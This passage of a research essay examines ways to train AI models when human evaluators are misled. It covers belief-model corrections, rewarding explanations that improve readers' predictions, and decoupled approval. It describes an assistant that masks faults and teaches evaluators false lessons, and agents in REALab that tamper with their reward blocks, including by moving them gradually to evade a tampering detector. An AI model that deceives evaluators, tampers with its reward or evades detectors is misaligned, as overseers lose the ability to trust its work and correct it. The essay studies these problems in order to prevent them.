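- a **feature belief function**, which gives the extent to which the evaluator believes each feature is present, given what they see
- a set of **valid reward objects**, the possible ways of valuing the features.

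True value is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by the extent to which the feature is really present. A rating is the same sum, but it uses the extent to which the evaluator believes each feature is present. Developers infer each feature's value from the ratings, then apply those values to what really happened.

The web-page example fits this exactly with two features, "fast" (worth 2) and "repaired" (worth 8). A masked page is fast but not repaired, so its true value is 2. A repaired page has both features, so its true value is 10. An evaluator who has read the lesson thinks any fast page is 90% likely to be repaired, so they rate it 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2.

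Suppose developers know that rating, the 90% figure, and a rating of 2 for a page whose explanation admitted that the fault remained. They can infer from the second rating that speed alone is worth 2, and then from the first that repair is worth 7.2 / 0.9 = 8. These are the right values even though the evaluator was misled, and a policy trained on them would earn 2 for masking the fault and an average of 6 for attempting a repair.

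Without the honest page, this would fail, because a rating of 9.2 for a fast page would fit equally well if speed were worth 9.2 and repair were worth nothing. Lang and Forré call the remaining possibilities the "ambiguity", and call a belief model "complete" if there is no ambiguity. A model is complete if the real features of every run are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believes they see in some observation. In practice, evaluators have to notice each kind of fault sometimes, but not every time.

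The paper's example is a reviewer who fails to spot a security hole in a program. If the reviewer never recognises a hole, the feedback is compatible with a reward that favours holes. Adding one program with a hole that the reviewer recognises removes the ambiguity, even if the reviewer still misses the original hole.

Nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker condition. One belief model covers another if, for every way of valuing features in the second model, some way of valuing features in the first gives every run the same true value and every observation the same rating. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the evaluator's real belief model, any feature values that reproduce the evaluator's ratings in that model also give every run its true value.

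For example, developers might use the features "masked fast page" and "repaired fast page", while the evaluator thinks in terms of "fast" and "repaired". The developers' values would be 2 and 10 instead of 2 and 8. With q set to 90% in both models, every rating and true value is the same, so the developers' model covers the evaluator's.

Covering gives developers some freedom about concepts, but they still have to get the strength of the evaluator's beliefs right. If they assume that the evaluator is 50% sure of a repair when the correct figure is 90%, they will infer that repair is worth 14.4 rather than 8. In this example, repair still ranks ahead of masking, but the mistake could lead a policy to attempt repairs that aren't worth the effort.

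A belief model that captures how the lesson changes q will correct for that change, and the same is true of the claim about one page. But the theory treats belief as a fixed response to what the evaluator sees, so the observation would have to include every explanation the evaluator has read and still remembers. The evaluator also keeps believing the lesson, so developers would need to make the same correction wherever they use that person's judgement.

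The proposal is entirely theoretical so far. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal features as the ontology. To estimate what evaluators believe, developers could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their practical proposal. A model told to imitate someone who misses the slow query might still represent the slow query internally, and the correction would then start from the wrong beliefs. If the model can't tell a masked page from a repaired one, developers can't apply the recovered values to the right pages.

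### Rewarding explanations that improve predictions

Developers could reward explanations for teaching true lessons, rather than correct for false ones. Paul Christiano's "learning the prior" proposal is an early version of this idea. Developers would search for a body of text that people find plausible and that lets them predict known cases accurately. People would then use that text to judge cases where the answer isn't known.

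Trainers could apply the procedure to a single explanation by asking readers about new cases before and after they read it, and rewarding the improvement. Each prediction could carry a penalty of (belief − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the page was repaired and 0 if it was masked. The explanation's reward would then be the fall in the average penalty.

This would separate the two assistants described earlier, whose identical lesson raises a reader's belief that a fast page is repaired from 50% to 90%, although only one of them usually repairs its pages:

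| | 90% of the new fast pages are repaired | 20% of the new fast pages are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty before the lesson | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average penalty after the lesson | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Reward for the explanation | +0.16 | −0.40 |

An honest explanation that lowered the reader's belief to 30% would earn +0.08 on the second set of pages, so admitting a masked fault would no longer reduce the assistant's reward for its explanation.

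The closest training experiments base the reward on predictions about the model rather than about the world. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's written reasoning if it lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Most of the tests change the question by removing a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Good reasoning should reveal whether the model would have answered differently without the cue.

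The training improved detection of planted cues by 35 points, but the second model's predictions improved by only 2 points on varied questions about related topics. The gain in detection also didn't extend to cues that argue against an answer, which suggests the trained model had learned something fairly specific about how to report being persuaded.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with varied cases when they trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The skill carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted cues. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results, though such explanations are closer to what an evaluator reads.

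Neither experiment would remove the false lesson that fast pages have no faults. Hase and Potts point out that a model can pass their test and still defer to the professor, as long as it reveals that it does. Similarly, an assistant could learn to report that it saves copies of slow pages, which would correct the false claim, but still teach the false lesson. Researchers could use the before-and-after procedure in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to test for this lesson if they asked readers to predict whether a page is really repaired instead of predicting the model's next answer.

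A false causal lesson can still improve a reader's predictions. In the earlier example of long comments and sound code, a reader who comes to believe that comments prevent failures will better predict which new programs fail, so the false lesson earns a reward. The test therefore has to include interventions, such as asking whether a program would fail more often if someone deleted its comments.

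The new cases also have to resemble the ones evaluators will see later, so developers would need to update them as the policy changes. They would need to hide the cases from the policy too, because it could otherwise earn its reward by putting the answers in its explanations.

Developers would also need a steady supply of new readers, because someone who has already learned a lesson can't give the "before" prediction for the next explanation on the same subject. Models could stand in for these readers if developers first checked that a model's gain matches a person's. Developers could check this by giving the before-and-after test to both people and models, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* does.

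### Feedback on actions the policy didn't take

The last proposal aims to stop a policy from benefiting when its actions distort the feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the policy choose two actions independently at each step. It carries out the first and is trained only on the evaluator's opinion of the second.

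To see why this can work, suppose the action taken shifts the feedback by an amount c, whatever the policy asks about. Training adjusts the policy by the feedback multiplied by a term that makes the queried action more likely. Because the policy chose the two actions independently, the shift contributes, on average,

(average of c) × (average of the term for the queried action).

The second average is always zero because the actions' probabilities sum to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The distortion therefore cancels out, even if the evaluator never notices it.

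Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated world built by Kumar and colleagues where agents can move the blocks that store their reward. An episode counted as tampering if the agent moved the blocks enough to change its feedback by more than ten points.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
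| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from using approval scores, even without decoupling. An approval score accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can maximise it one step at a time and has no reason to set up tampering for later. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that couldn't affect its reward. At that level, agents were probably disturbing the blocks by accident.

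The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector responded in 98% of episodes when the researchers tried it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. If a developer penalised a policy whenever a lie detector responded, the policy could similarly learn to lie without setting it off.

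Explanations are a harder case than blocks. The proof holds only if the distortion is the same whatever the policy asks about, and Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise the feedback on themselves. A persuasive explanation raises its own rating because the evaluator has to read it before rating it, so asking about an explanation affects the evaluator in much the same way as giving it.

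Decoupling helps more against a lesson that carries over to later ratings. Suppose the assistant has already taught the lesson in one reply, and the evaluator now judges proposals for another page by the page each would produce. The evaluator's new belief adds 3.2 points to a proposal that masks the delay. It adds only 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92 points to a proposal that attempts the repair, because the repair produces a fast page 60% of the time. The 1.92 points that both proposals gain cancel out, but the masking proposal's other 1.28 points still push the policy towards masking. The earlier reply gets no credit for these added points, so they don't train the policy to teach the lesson more often.

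Judging proposals could also let the evaluator notice the masking before seeing a fast page, for example when a proposal reads "store a copy of the page and leave the query as it is." That depends on the policy describing its plan accurately and on the evaluator knowing what a saved copy does. Uesato and colleagues assume that evaluators understand the environment well enough to judge actions correctly, and in their experiments a network trained on the true reward supplied the approval. An evaluator who has learned the false lesson no longer meets that assumption.

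Developers could get more from decoupling by having one group of people read the assistant's explanations and another judge its proposed actions without seeing them. The explanations then couldn't affect the second group's ratings, and developers could separately reward the assistant for explanations that improve the first group's predictions. This would work well for changes to a web page, which a technician can judge from the code, but badly for a mathematical proof, where the explanation is the work being rated.
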